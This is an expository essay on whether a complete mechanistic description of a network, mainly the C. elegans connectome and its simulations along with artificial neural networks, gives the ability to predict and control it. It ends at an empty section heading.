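# Does a complete mechanistic description of a network yield the ability to control it?

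## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A complete mechanistic description of a network is an account of all its parts and how they interact. The network may be a nervous system, whose parts are living cells, or an artificial neural network, whose parts are numbers in a computer program. Neuroscientists have worked on such descriptions for decades, mostly in small animals. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour, have begun seeking them for AI models. Many people in both fields expect that anyone with such a description could predict what the network does and steer it. This expectation can be tested because biologists have had the wiring of one animal, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, since 1986, and the developers of an artificial network have every number in it once training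 ends.

### Neurons, signals and weights

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Most signals cross synapses, where the sending cell releases a chemical and receptors on the receiving cell respond to it. An excitatory signal makes the receiving neuron more active, and an inhibitory signal makes it less active. The effect depends on the receptors, so one cell can excite one neighbour and inhibit another. Neurons also exchange signals through gap junctions, small channels that let electric current flow directly between cells. A connectome is a map of neurons and their connections.

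Neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, are chemicals that change how neurons respond, sometimes for minutes or hours. They diffuse through tissue and often reach cells with no wired connection to their source, so a connectome does not show all their targets.

Researchers often use calcium imaging to observe neural activity. When a neuron becomes active, calcium enters it and makes a fluorescent protein inside the cell glow more brightly, which a microscope can film. To intervene, researchers use optogenetics, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as using light to control neurons with added light-sensitive channels. They also use ablation, removing or silencing a part to see what changes.

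An artificial network consists of units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the units that feed into it. The weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. A positive weight works roughly like an excitatory connection and a negative weight like an inhibitory one. Training adjusts the weights, which then usually stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Unlike a biologist studying a worm, a developer can read the weights and activations exactly and rerun the network at will.

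### From description to control in four steps

The most ambitious version of the inference comes from neuroscience. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) propose to find the function that turns inputs into output for each neuron and muscle cell of the nematode, including the effects of chemicals that travel outside the synapses. They would then join these functions and connect them to a simulated body in a simulated world. They want a "causally correct 'digital twin'", a model that reacts to any stimulation as the living animal does and so predicts the result of every possible experiment. They list developing new therapies among its uses.

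Philosophers of science make a more general claim. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and activities responsible for a behaviour, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count it as a key virtue of such explanations that they clarify how someone might change or control that behaviour. Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

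1. Simulation: a complete description lets people simulate the network.
2. Prediction: the simulation correctly predicts the effects of interventions that nobody has tried.
3. Search: from those predictions, people can find an intervention that gives a behaviour they want.
4. Application: people can carry out that intervention on the real network, and its effect holds in new conditions.

Each step from simulation to control can fail. A simulation may reproduce every recording and still fail at prediction, and Haspel and colleagues warn that fitted models can reproduce correlations while getting the causes wrong. Search is hard because there are so many possible interventions. The nematode has 302 neurons, so an experimenter who could only switch neurons off, in any combination, would have 2³⁰² options, a number with 91 digits. Even with a perfect simulator that could predict the result of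 each option, the experimenter would still have to find a good one. Application then depends on whether tools can reach the right cells and on how those cells can affect the rest of the network. Control theorists study part of that problem as controllability, which is whether the available inputs can drive a system from any state to any other.

Research on a small circuit in the zebrafish larva has combined simulation and prediction. *A choice motif* describes a model by Koyama and colleagues of how the fish picks a direction when it turns away from a sudden stimulus. The turn depends on a pair of large cells, the Mauthner neurons, and on inhibitory neurons that hold them back. The model produced properly directed turns to strong stimuli only once the researchers let the inhibitory neurons on the two sides of the brain inhibit each other, and recordings from pairs of cells in living fish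 confirmed that these connections exist. The model then predicted that destroying the inhibitory neurons on one side would make the fish respond faster and turn more often towards the damaged side. Laser experiments confirmed both predictions. Someone who wanted the fish to favour one side could therefore destroy the inhibitory neurons on that side, so this case partly involves search as well. This control is crude because the cells do not come back, but it required nothing like a complete description of the fish's brain.

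### Four meanings of "complete description"

People use "complete mechanistic description" to mean at least four things, and the four steps look very different depending on which one a researcher has.

The sparsest mechanistic description gives only the wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, a review mostly about the fruit fly, call such maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. The number of synapses between two cells is not a direct measure of how strongly one affects the other, and the map leaves out how each cell responds over time, which neuromodulators are present and how experience alters the connections.

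A very small network shows how much that leaves open. Take two neurons, A and B, each with a connection to the other. Let x and y stand for their activity above or below its resting level, and let w stand for the strength of both connections, positive if they excite and negative if they inhibit. Each neuron drifts back to rest while the other pushes on it:

dx/dt = −x + wy

dy/dt = −y + wx

Adding the equations shows that the sum x + y fades at the rate 1 − w, and subtracting them shows that the difference x − y fades at the rate 1 + w. With w = 0.8, the difference fades nine times as fast as the sum, so the two neurons soon move together. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, after two units of time A is at 0.35 and B at 0.32. With w = −0.8, the rates swap, and after the same time A is at 0.35 and B at −0.32. In both cases the activity eventually dies away. If w is above 1 or below −1, the pattern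 that faded more slowly grows instead, until the neurons reach the limits of their activity. The excitatory pair then settles with both neurons high or both low, and the inhibitory pair with one high and one low. If A excites B while B inhibits A, A raises B, and B then pushes A below its resting level. All of these networks have the same wiring diagram, with two dots and two arrows.

Such pairs occur in animals. *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming* reports that the inhibitory neurons acting on the fruit fly's leg flexor muscles and those acting on its extensor muscles connect to each other, which may help time the alternation between flexing and extending.

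Each connection of unknown sign doubles the number of candidate networks, so ten such connections leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the ten connections came from five neurons, and each neuron had the same sign at all its outputs, only 32 candidates would remain, but it is unsafe to assume a shared sign because receptors also affect the sign. Differences in strength and timing, which are not included in these counts, would add more candidates. Many candidates may behave alike for a given purpose, though, so a researcher may not need to tell them all apart.

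A fuller description therefore adds the signs and strengths of the connections and the dynamics of the cells. These are hard to infer from recordings. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls work with Judith Eisen in the early 1980s on three types of neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit, where nine different circuits all fitted their recordings. They identified the real one by inactivating neurons singly and in pairs. This showed that one cell type inhibited another through a third type, by way of gap junctions, and not directly as it had seemed. The example is a reason to expect problems with any description based only on passive observation.

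An exact copy that can be run is a still more complete description. No such copy exists for any animal, but one exists for every artificial network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have all of a trained network's weights and elementary operations but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that researchers also know such a network's learning rule and entire history of training examples, and raises the question of what understanding it would then consist of. For anyone with a runnable copy, simulation is already done and prediction takes one run per question, so nearly all the remaining difficulty is in search and application. But a developer who wants to know how a change will affect the network's response to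 every input that users might supply cannot run them all.

That is why many researchers want an account of the algorithm that a person can follow. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. Wiring diagrams, measured circuits and runnable copies all describe the parts, and working out the algorithm from them takes further work. *Mechanistic?* (2024) gives an example of such an algorithm in language models. Given the letters ABABA, a model can predict B because some of its components locate an earlier A and others attend to whatever came after it. This account covers any repeated sequence, including those nobody has run through the model. Under the strictest definition that *Mechanistic?* reports, a complete account would trace the whole causal path from input to output. Many studies stop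 well short of this, and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticizes them for treating the location of a component with a causal effect as the mechanism.

A central disagreement is whether a short account always exists. Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, while nobody has found a compact set of rules for Go. They suspect that networks with broad abilities resemble Go, because most of what such a network contains is detail about a complicated world. An opposing argument from physics is that temperature and pressure are enough to predict and control a gas, even though no one can list the positions of all its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this carries over to brains, since atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories,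 while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They allow that a lossy summary could be useful for something simple like eye movements. The disagreement is partly about standards, because a summary too rough to play Go might still be good enough to prevent one blunder. Williams and colleagues likewise hold that no single way of dividing a network into parts is the correct one, and that a division useful for controlling outputs may differ from one useful for detecting deception.

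### Explanation, prediction and control

Explanation, prediction and control can each occur without the others. Friction between continental plates explains the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but this explanation did not supply the date, and nobody could have held the plates still. A sailor who knows nothing of air pressure can learn that storms tend to follow a falling barometer and use this to predict them, but cannot explain a storm or stop it by pushing the needle back up. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without any forecast of the weather or account of where the heat escapes. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that a randomised trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery while its mechanism remains unknown. Control always involves predicting that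 a particular action will have a particular result, but it need not involve a general ability to predict the system.

Control requires knowledge of causes, as the barometer example also shows. On interventionist accounts of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E. The intervention has to be "surgical", meaning that it affects E only through C. Moving the barometer's needle does not change the storm, so the reading does not cause the storm. A drug that works only as a placebo also fails the test, because the act of treatment helps the patient, not the drug itself.

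Ablation often falls short of that surgical ideal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on the zebra finch, a songbird. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region of its brain, singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song worsens for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect overstates what the region contributes. Similarly, when researchers ablate one component of a language model, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. An ablation can thus show that a part matters without showing what it does, and it can mislead researchers about how large an effect a lasting change would have.

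Interventionists also tie explanation to control. For them, explaining an outcome means being able to say how it would have differed if its causes had differed, which is what someone needs to know to control it. This is probably the best philosophical argument for inferring control from description, but it holds only over the range of conditions in which the description is accurate. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension, F = −kX, and anyone who knows k can set the force by setting the extension. A spring pulled too far breaks, and the equation no longer holds. Control is likely to run into such limits because it pushes a system away from the states in which people studied it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) reports a student project in control theory that failed in this way: a model can reproduce most of a system's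 behaviour, but its errors may grow badly once the control input drives the system into a regime that the model handles poorly.

Developers can also change a network without first describing its finished state. Lillicrap and Kording argue that knowing the learning rule, the architecture and the training objective is far more useful for altering a network than knowing its weights. For example, a developer who wants an image classifier to recognise a new breed of dog can add pictures of the breed to the training data and retrain the classifier without reading its weights.

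## The nematode wiring diagram and attempts to simulate the worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. Every adult hermaphrodite, the sex that most laboratories study, has the same 302 identifiable neurons, and biologists have named each one. They have had this worm's connectome, or wiring diagram, far longer than any other animal's, so it provides the longest record of what people can do with one.

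### From micrographs to a map

In the 1960s the biologist Sydney Brenner and his colleagues adopted the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* to study how a complete nervous system develops and works, and they planned to map all its synapses. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* explains that they had a reasonable chance of success because the worm is only 1 millimetre long and 70 micrometres across. The group cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each neuron by hand from image to image. They recorded a connection wherever they saw a synapse or gap junction between two cells. John White and colleagues published the result in 1986. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), it was the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal, and it took another 26 years for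 more powerful computers and other advances to make new studies of this kind possible.

The 1986 map was a composite of five worms and had gaps. The largest was among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord, which runs along the belly and drives crawling. Some later users filled this gap by assuming that the untraced neurons resembled those White had traced. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) added new micrographs instead. They also checked the records against each other, so that every synapse listed as leaving one neuron was also listed as arriving at another. Their version still lacked some synapses in thinly sampled nerve cords, and probably many gap junctions, which are hard to see in micrographs. In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) counted 39 neurons whose connections were partly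 missing.

In 2019 Cook and colleagues published whole-body connectomes of both adult sexes, including the muscles. They estimated the size of each synapse by counting the slices it spans (Emmons, 2024, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*). For almost the same set of neurons, *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* gives 2,194 chemical connections in Varshney's 2011 data and 3,565 in Cook's. If the later count is right, simulations built on the 2011 map left out more than a third of the connections.

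### What the map leaves out

Varshney and colleagues could see the direction of a chemical synapse in their micrographs, but not whether it excites, inhibits or modulates the receiving cell. They also could not see whether a gap junction passes current in both directions. Where one sending terminal touches two neighbouring cells, they could not tell which of the two receives the signal. Synapse size might indicate strength, but the hourglass study did not use the sizes Cook reported because it is unclear how size affects transmission.

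OpenWorm's *DD027* (2026), a draft design document from an open-source project to simulate the worm, gives two examples of cell behaviour that the wiring diagram does not show. The smell neuron AWA fires all-or-none pulses, whereas OpenWorm's standard model assumes that neurons signal through smooth voltage changes. In RIA, a neuron that links other neurons, different parts of a single fibre carry separate calcium signals, which together encode the direction of head movement.

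*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the signals carried outside the synapses by neuropeptides, which are small protein-like neuromodulators. According to OpenWorm's modelling roadmap (2026), the map contains 31,479 interactions between peptides and receptors, almost nine times the number of chemical connections in Cook's data.

### The touch circuit

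The best-known success of the wiring diagram concerns the worm's escape from touch. A light touch on the head makes the worm crawl backwards, and one on the tail makes it crawl forwards. Researchers first traced the connections of the touch-sensitive cells in electron micrographs. Martin Chalfie and colleagues (1985) then killed neurons with a laser and tested how the worms responded to touch, as *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* describes.

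The candidate neurons came from the wiring diagram. The touch neurons connect directly, through synapses and gap junctions, to a handful of cells called command interneurons. By Emmons's count, which weights each connection by the size of its synapses, these cells supply 62% of the chemical input to the motor neurons of the ventral cord. With the diagram, an experimenter can begin with about ten interneurons. Killing every possible pair of the worm's neurons would mean testing 45,451 combinations.

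The ablations showed which candidate neurons the escape reflex depends on. According to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, the ALM pair and AVM drive the backward escape, and the PLM pair drives the forward one. PVM also responds to gentle touch towards the rear, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape. Recordings of PVM's activity would have suggested that it had a part in the reflex, and only interventions could show that the reflex does not depend on it.

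Experimenters can now trigger the reflex with light. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* describes worms whose touch neurons respond to light. Shining light on the part of the body that contains AVM and the ALM pair made the worms reverse. When the researchers also used light to silence the command interneurons, the reversal weakened. The light silenced several other types of neuron as well, but the result fits the route inferred from the wiring.

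Researchers gained control of one behaviour this way without simulating the worm. They used the wiring diagram to narrow the search and experiments to complete it. The method works less well deeper in the nervous system. Emmons reports that the functions of 26 of the 46 classes of interneuron are still largely unknown, partly because researchers have good behavioural tests for only some abilities, such as following chemicals. The density of the connections is another obstacle. Thirteen little-studied classes of interneuron in the ventral cord together connect directly to 59% of the worm's neurons and reach 98% within two steps, so tracing connections from these cells barely narrows the search.

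Emmons used an algorithm to sort neurons and muscles into ten groups with dense internal connections. The groups correspond roughly to kinds of behaviour, and he used them to propose hypotheses about the functions of most of the less familiar interneurons, which experiments could then test. Emmons acknowledges that the boundaries between groups are partly arbitrary. For example, the algorithm separated two neurons from close relatives that probably do the same job.

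### Simulations of the worm

A simulation needs values for everything the diagram omits, and the projects differ mainly in where they got them. An essay in Asterisk (2025) traces the effort back to 1991, when Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of how the worm moves. In the late 1990s the NemaSys project at the University of Oregon planned to simulate the body, the senses and every neuron and synapse. The Perfect C. elegans Project in Japan had similar aims. In the blog post *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, Kaufman (2011) found no published simulation from NemaSys and only an initial report from the Japanese project.

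Around 2004, a group at Hiroshima University got further with a simulated worm that backed away from a simulated poke on the head. The group took the wiring from White's map but set the connection weights with a machine-learning algorithm that searched for values producing a realistic response. Because the model was fitted to retreat, the retreat is weak evidence that it works like a worm.

Boyle, Berri and Cohen had more success with a narrower aim in *Gait modulation in C. elegans*. Worms swim in liquid, crawl on dense gel and move in intermediate ways in media between the two. Their model of forward movement combines a control system driven by sensory feedback with a physical model of the body, and it reproduces the whole transition with a single mechanism. Evidently, a model can account for one behaviour well without including everything else the worm does.

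David Dalrymple, then at MIT, started the Nemaload project because he thought the connectome was of little help for simulation. He compared it to a circuit schematic with all the component symbols removed. He planned to use optogenetics to disturb individual neurons in living worms thousands of times, record the effects on the rest of the network, and have a statistical program choose each new disturbance. These measurements would have supplied the simulation's parameters. In 2011 he expected to finish within two or three years, and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, apparently before making the measurements.

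OpenWorm also began in 2011 but took the opposite approach, building the framework first and adding data as they arrived. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, describe a simulated nervous system that activates simulated muscles, which bend a soft body in a fluid. The wiring and anatomy came from data, but the developers set the neurons' dynamics by hand. They wanted to model the ion channels, pores in the cell membrane that shape the cell's electrical activity, but electrode recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's channels. For many of the others, they built models from similar channels in other species. Signals travelled only from neurons to body, so the simulated neurons received no sensory input from the body.

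In February 2026 OpenWorm's model still had 302 identical neurons. They shared four types of ion channel borrowed from studies of muscle, and every synapse had the same baseline strength. According to the project's roadmap, the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's. This is weak evidence that the model moves realistically, because a standard run covers 15 milliseconds, and a real worm on agar takes about 4.2 seconds to complete one cycle of bending. The project's tool for checking movement automatically was also broken. OpenWorm planned to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes. It scheduled the simulation of withdrawal from touch, which Chalfie studied in 1985, for the end of 2026.

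A simulation can make accurate predictions even when some of its parameters come from other species. OpenWorm cites a 2012 model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* by Karr and colleagues, who collected more than 1,900 parameters from about 900 publications. Around 30% of the parameters came from other species, yet the model was right 79% of the time about whether the bacterium could survive without a given gene. However, the worm has about 20,000 genes, compared with the bacterium's 525.

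A team led by Lei Ma published a more detailed model of the worm in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulated nervous system and a body with 96 muscles in a three-dimensional fluid. The simulated worm senses a food gradient, its neurons respond, its muscles move it, and the movement changes what it senses next. Each neuron has several compartments, so a signal can differ from one part of the cell to another.

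The measured inputs included the wiring, the shapes of the neurons and electrical recordings from five of them. According to OpenWorm's design document, the team tuned the ion channels of those five until their responses matched the recordings, then used the same values for other neurons in the same functional groups. It placed the synapses at random, following the distances seen in micrographs. The team also adjusted the connection weights until the simulated activity resembled recordings of the worm's brain. OpenWorm counts 136 neurons built in this way, while Ma's institute describes a network of all 302. Altering the model's synapses changes how it moves, but this tests the model only if someone makes the same alteration in a living worm.

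In *Dynamic Worm*, Kim and Shlizerman (2018) of the University of Washington injected simulated current into their model's neurons and found that only precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons made it crawl or turn coherently. Yet the optogenetic experiments showed that light on a few touch neurons is enough to make a real worm reverse. The difference may arise because a living worm's other neurons are already active, or because the model's assumed values are wrong. Either way, someone using such a model to look for interventions might discard simple ones that work. A later model from the same university, described in the thesis *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, combines the complete connectome with seven modules for processes such as muscle activity and feedback from the body. It reproduces forward and backward movement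 in response to the stimuli known to cause them.

### Many circuits that steer towards salt

Most of these projects settled on one set of values for the unknown parameters. Izquierdo and Beer asked how many different sets would work. They studied how the worm steers towards salt, which its bacterial food releases. As it crawls, the worm sweeps its head from side to side, compares the salt concentration on each side and gradually turns towards the higher one.

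Izquierdo and Beer began by searching the connectome for the circuit responsible. The paths from all the main chemical-sensing neurons to all the motor neurons of the head and neck passed through 91% of the worm's neurons. Earlier experiments had identified the ASE pair as the main salt sensors and had shown that four motor neurons, called SMB, set how widely the body bends. Even the paths between these two groups passed through 88% of the neurons. Izquierdo and Beer then kept only paths of three steps and dropped any connection with a single contact. This left ten cells: the ASE pair, two pairs of interneurons called AIY and AIZ, and the four SMB neurons. They had not selected AIY and AIZ in advance, and experiments had already linked both to this behaviour, so the search had found relevant cells.

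Each interneuron i in their model follows this equation:

τ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Σⱼ gⱼᵢ(yⱼ − yᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here y is a neuron's voltage relative to rest, and τ sets how quickly it changes. The first sum is the input from chemical synapses. The weight w gives the sign and strength of each synapse, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and θ shifts the range of voltages over which the sending neuron has an effect. The second sum is the current through gap junctions, which pulls the voltages of connected cells together, and I is any outside input. The connectome shows which values of w and g are zero, but not what the other values are.

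Izquierdo and Beer searched for the missing values with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random candidates and repeatedly varies the better ones. Each candidate specified 20 parameters. Its score was 1 minus the ratio of the simulated worm's average distance from the salt peak to its starting distance, so a worm that never got closer scored zero. Of 100 runs of the search, 17 failed to produce a worm that navigated efficiently, and 27 produced one that scored at least 0.75. Those 27 worms did equally well in a gradient of a different shape from the one used in the search.

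The 27 circuits had the same wiring and very similar behaviour, but their parameters varied widely. This is an example of degeneracy, in which networks with different parameters produce the same behaviour. In some circuits, one of the two AIY cells responded to both rises and falls in salt while its partner responded to neither. In others, the partner responded to changes in one direction only.

An ensemble like this can make a prediction when all its models give the same result. Killing either of the two AIZ cells made all 27 simulated worms steer much worse. All 27 also corrected their course more strongly when heading away from the salt than when heading towards it, which nobody had yet checked in real worms. Someone who wanted to impair a worm's steering could therefore choose an AIZ cell without knowing which of the 27 circuits was closest to the real one. An AIY cell would be a riskier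 choice, because killing one severely impaired steering in most of the simulated worms but left some able to steer.

Disagreements among the ensemble's members show which measurements would decide between them. If killing one AIY cell ruins a real worm's steering and killing the other does nothing, the first cell carries all the information. If killing either cell impairs steering, unequal damage would suggest that the two cells cover different ranges of salt change, while equal damage would suggest that both cover the full range. Measurements can also narrow down which synapses are excitatory and which are inhibitory. The path from a salt sensor to a motor neuron crosses three chemical synapses, which allows 2³ = 8 combinations. Izquierdo and Beer calculated that finding out when in the bending cycle the motor neurons are most sensitive would rule out half of them.

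In 24 of the 27 circuits in the ensemble, the gap junction between the AIZ cells mattered more than the one between the AIY cells. Such proportions are not probabilities, because they reflect how the algorithm searched as well as what the worm might be like. All 27 circuits also rest on the assumption that ten cells are enough. Restoring the single-contact connections would add 13 neurons, and these might compensate for a lost AIZ cell. The existing experiments could not show whether they do, because researchers had killed both AIY cells or both AIZ cells together. Killing either pair in the ten-cell model cuts the only route from sensors to muscles, so the simulated worm has to fail.

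The difficulty grows with the size of the model. *Generation of biophysical neuron model parameters from recorded electrophysiological responses* estimates that detailed models of all the worm's neurons would need hundreds of parameters per neuron, or tens of thousands in total. It also warns that different parameter values can reproduce similar activity even in a single neuron.

### The debate over worm emulation

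Kaufman reviewed the worm projects because he wanted to know when people might achieve whole brain emulation, running a copy of a brain as software. In 2011 he guessed that a simulated worm was about ten years away. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told him that David Hall, who had worked on the original connectome, advised against simulating the worm with existing data because so little was known about how its neurons and synapses function. Hayworth thought a well-studied part of the mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be easier to simulate.

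Stephen Larson, one of OpenWorm's founders, disagreed. He argued that biologists know more about the worm than about any piece of mammalian brain, and that the signs of synapses are "known unknowns" that a simulation can leave blank until someone measures them. Building the simulation early, he argued, would show experimenters which measurements to make. Izquierdo and Beer's work supports this point, since they derived a list of specific experiments from a model with many unknowns. But many of OpenWorm's blanks were still unfilled 15 years later, which supports Hall's position.

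News reports in 2014 announced that researchers had uploaded a worm's mind into a robot. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman replied that the robot's connection weights did not come from any worm and appeared to be just +1 or −1. He added that real worms can learn, for instance to seek out a temperature they associate with food, and that simulations with fixed weights cannot. He proposed training two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scanning both, and checking whether the simulated worms respond as their originals did. A generic model fitted to typical worm behaviour would fail this test.

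In 2021 another writer on the forum LessWrong reviewed the record and found no significant progress in the ten years since Kaufman's first post. Commenters blamed a lack of money and of data from living worms. Dalrymple had earlier said that with $1 million in seed funding he would not have had to cancel Nemaload when he did. The two explanations are compatible, since money would have paid for collecting the data. Both imply that nobody has yet tested whether a full description of the worm would produce a working simulation. The failures are good evidence that wiring alone is not enough to simulate the worm, but much weaker evidence about what a fuller description would allow.

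The essay in Asterisk argues that the necessary tools now exist. Microscopes can film activity throughout a living worm's brain, and the author proposes to record thousands of worms and use machine learning to infer the properties of every neuron and connection. To count as a success, a simulated worm should respond to a poke or a flash of light as a real one does, and keep behaving realistically without accumulating errors. The author concedes that signalling outside synapses and changes over the worm's life may make this harder. As with Marder's lobster circuit, recordings alone may not be enough, so success will depend largely on whether researchers also disturb the neurons. Dalrymple planned to do so, and other researchers have since measured how signals spread when they stimulate individual neurons in the worm's head.

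## Measured signals in the nematode compared with its wiring

For a long time researchers could not compare the worm's connectome with its brain activity neuron by neuron, because they could not identify the glowing cells. In 2021 a group led by Eviatar Yemini published a colour code for identifying the worm's neurons. Researchers then compared the labelled recordings with the wiring and found no correlation. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, some neuroscientists could not believe this result, although an independent team replicated it the following year.

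Those recordings showed only spontaneous activity. As with Marder's lobster circuit, several explanations can fit such recordings, and they can't show how a neuron affects others if it stays silent throughout. A better test of the wiring is to activate one neuron and see which others respond.

### Activating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons carried light-sensitive proteins, a calcium indicator and the coloured labels. They held each worm still but awake under a microscope and aimed a laser at a single neuron every 30 seconds, for up to half a second. A computer usually chose the target at random. They filmed the rest of the head throughout. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and covered 23,433 pairs of one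 stimulated neuron and one possible responder, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

A neuron may become active after a pulse by coincidence, so Randi and colleagues compared the responses with recordings in which they stimulated nothing. They counted a pair as functionally connected if its responses were strong and consistent enough to pass a threshold at which about 5% of the accepted pairs would be false alarms. Of the 23,433 pairs, 1,310 (about 6%) passed. A separate test identified pairs that probably had no functional connection because their responses were so close to background activity. Many pairs passed neither test, so the true number of functional connections is probably higher than 1,310.

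A functional connection covers every route a signal might take, including routes through other neurons. Among the pairs that passed, the shortest path through the wiring averaged 2.1 steps. Most responses also varied. The same neuron responded to some pulses and not others, and the strength, timing and even sign of its response could change between trials and between worms.

### Predictions from the wiring diagram

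Some results matched what the wiring suggested. The neurons AVE and AVA both take part in backward movement. AVE has many synapses and gap junctions onto AVA, and stimulating AVE activated AVA. Directly wired pairs of neurons were also more likely to have a functional connection. Yet a large fraction of directly wired pairs passed the test for having no functional connection.

Signals also travel by indirect routes, so comparing them directly with the wiring diagram is not quite fair. Randi and colleagues built a simulation that includes all routes. They took connection strengths from synapse counts and estimated the signs of the connections from the genes each neuron expresses. For the remaining parameters, they used values common in earlier models of the worm. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones.

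Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly in real worms, but overall agreement was poor. To measure it, Randi and colleagues multiplied all the predictions by whichever single number gave the best fit and calculated

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean response)

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the mean response for every pair, without using the wiring, scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0, so it did worse than guessing the mean.

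A model can score this badly and still contain some information. Suppose three pairs respond with strengths 1, 1 and 2, and a model predicts 0, 0 and 1. The best multiplier is 2, which gives predictions of 0, 0 and 2. The squared errors add up to 2. Predicting the mean, 4/3, for every pair gives squared errors that add up to only 2/3, so R² is 1 − 3 = −2. The model's highest prediction is for the strongest pair, but it predicts no response from two pairs that do respond. Randi and colleagues found such errors in the worm, where some pairs responded strongly although the model predicted almost no response.

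One possible cause of the poor agreement is that the assumed signs and strengths of the connections were wrong. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the signs and strengths to their measurements, allowing only connections that appear in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor.

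### Signals without wires

Another possible cause is that some signals bypass the wiring. To test this, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack the protein UNC-31. Neurons need this protein to release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators, but not to send ordinary signals across synapses. The mutants still had many functional connections, but in a smaller proportion of neuron pairs than normal worms. The wiring-based model also matched the mutants better than it matched normal worms, though still poorly. Signals that bypass the wiring therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

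The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest wired paths from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synaptic contacts, each found in only one of the four worms whose wiring the researchers used.

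Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that had a functional connection in normal worms but passed the test for having none in the mutants, and found 53. These pairs may communicate entirely without wires, and most of them express a matching neuropeptide and receptor. The search misses pairs that use both wired and wireless routes, so 53 is probably an underestimate. The signals were about as fast as those of other functional connections, and some took less than a second. A model that treats neuropeptides only as a slow background influence would therefore get these responses wrong.

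Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues based their neuropeptide map on gene activity instead of stimulation. They started with laboratory tests of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, then drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide, another has a matching receptor, and the two neurons' fibres run through the same bundle. Even with this limit on distance, the map connects more than a third of all possible pairs of neurons, while chemical synapses connect about 2.5%. Only 5% of the pairs with a peptide connection also have a chemical synapse.

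The map can show the importance of neurons that look unimportant in the wiring diagram. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but they have strong peptide connections with the rest of the nervous system. CAN and a throat neuron called M4 are the only neurons whose destruction kills the worm.

However, the peptide map shares some of the wiring diagram's weaknesses for prediction. It shows which signals are possible, but not when a neuron releases a peptide or what the peptide then does. For example, touch neurons make the worm more alert when they release the peptide FLP-20 briefly, but change the circuits for smell when they release it over a long period. The map is also incomplete, with receptors from only 51 of about 150 genes known or thought to encode peptide receptors. Adding the others would make it even denser and give an experimenter looking for the source of one response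 more candidates to test.

### Fitting the wiring to the stimulation data

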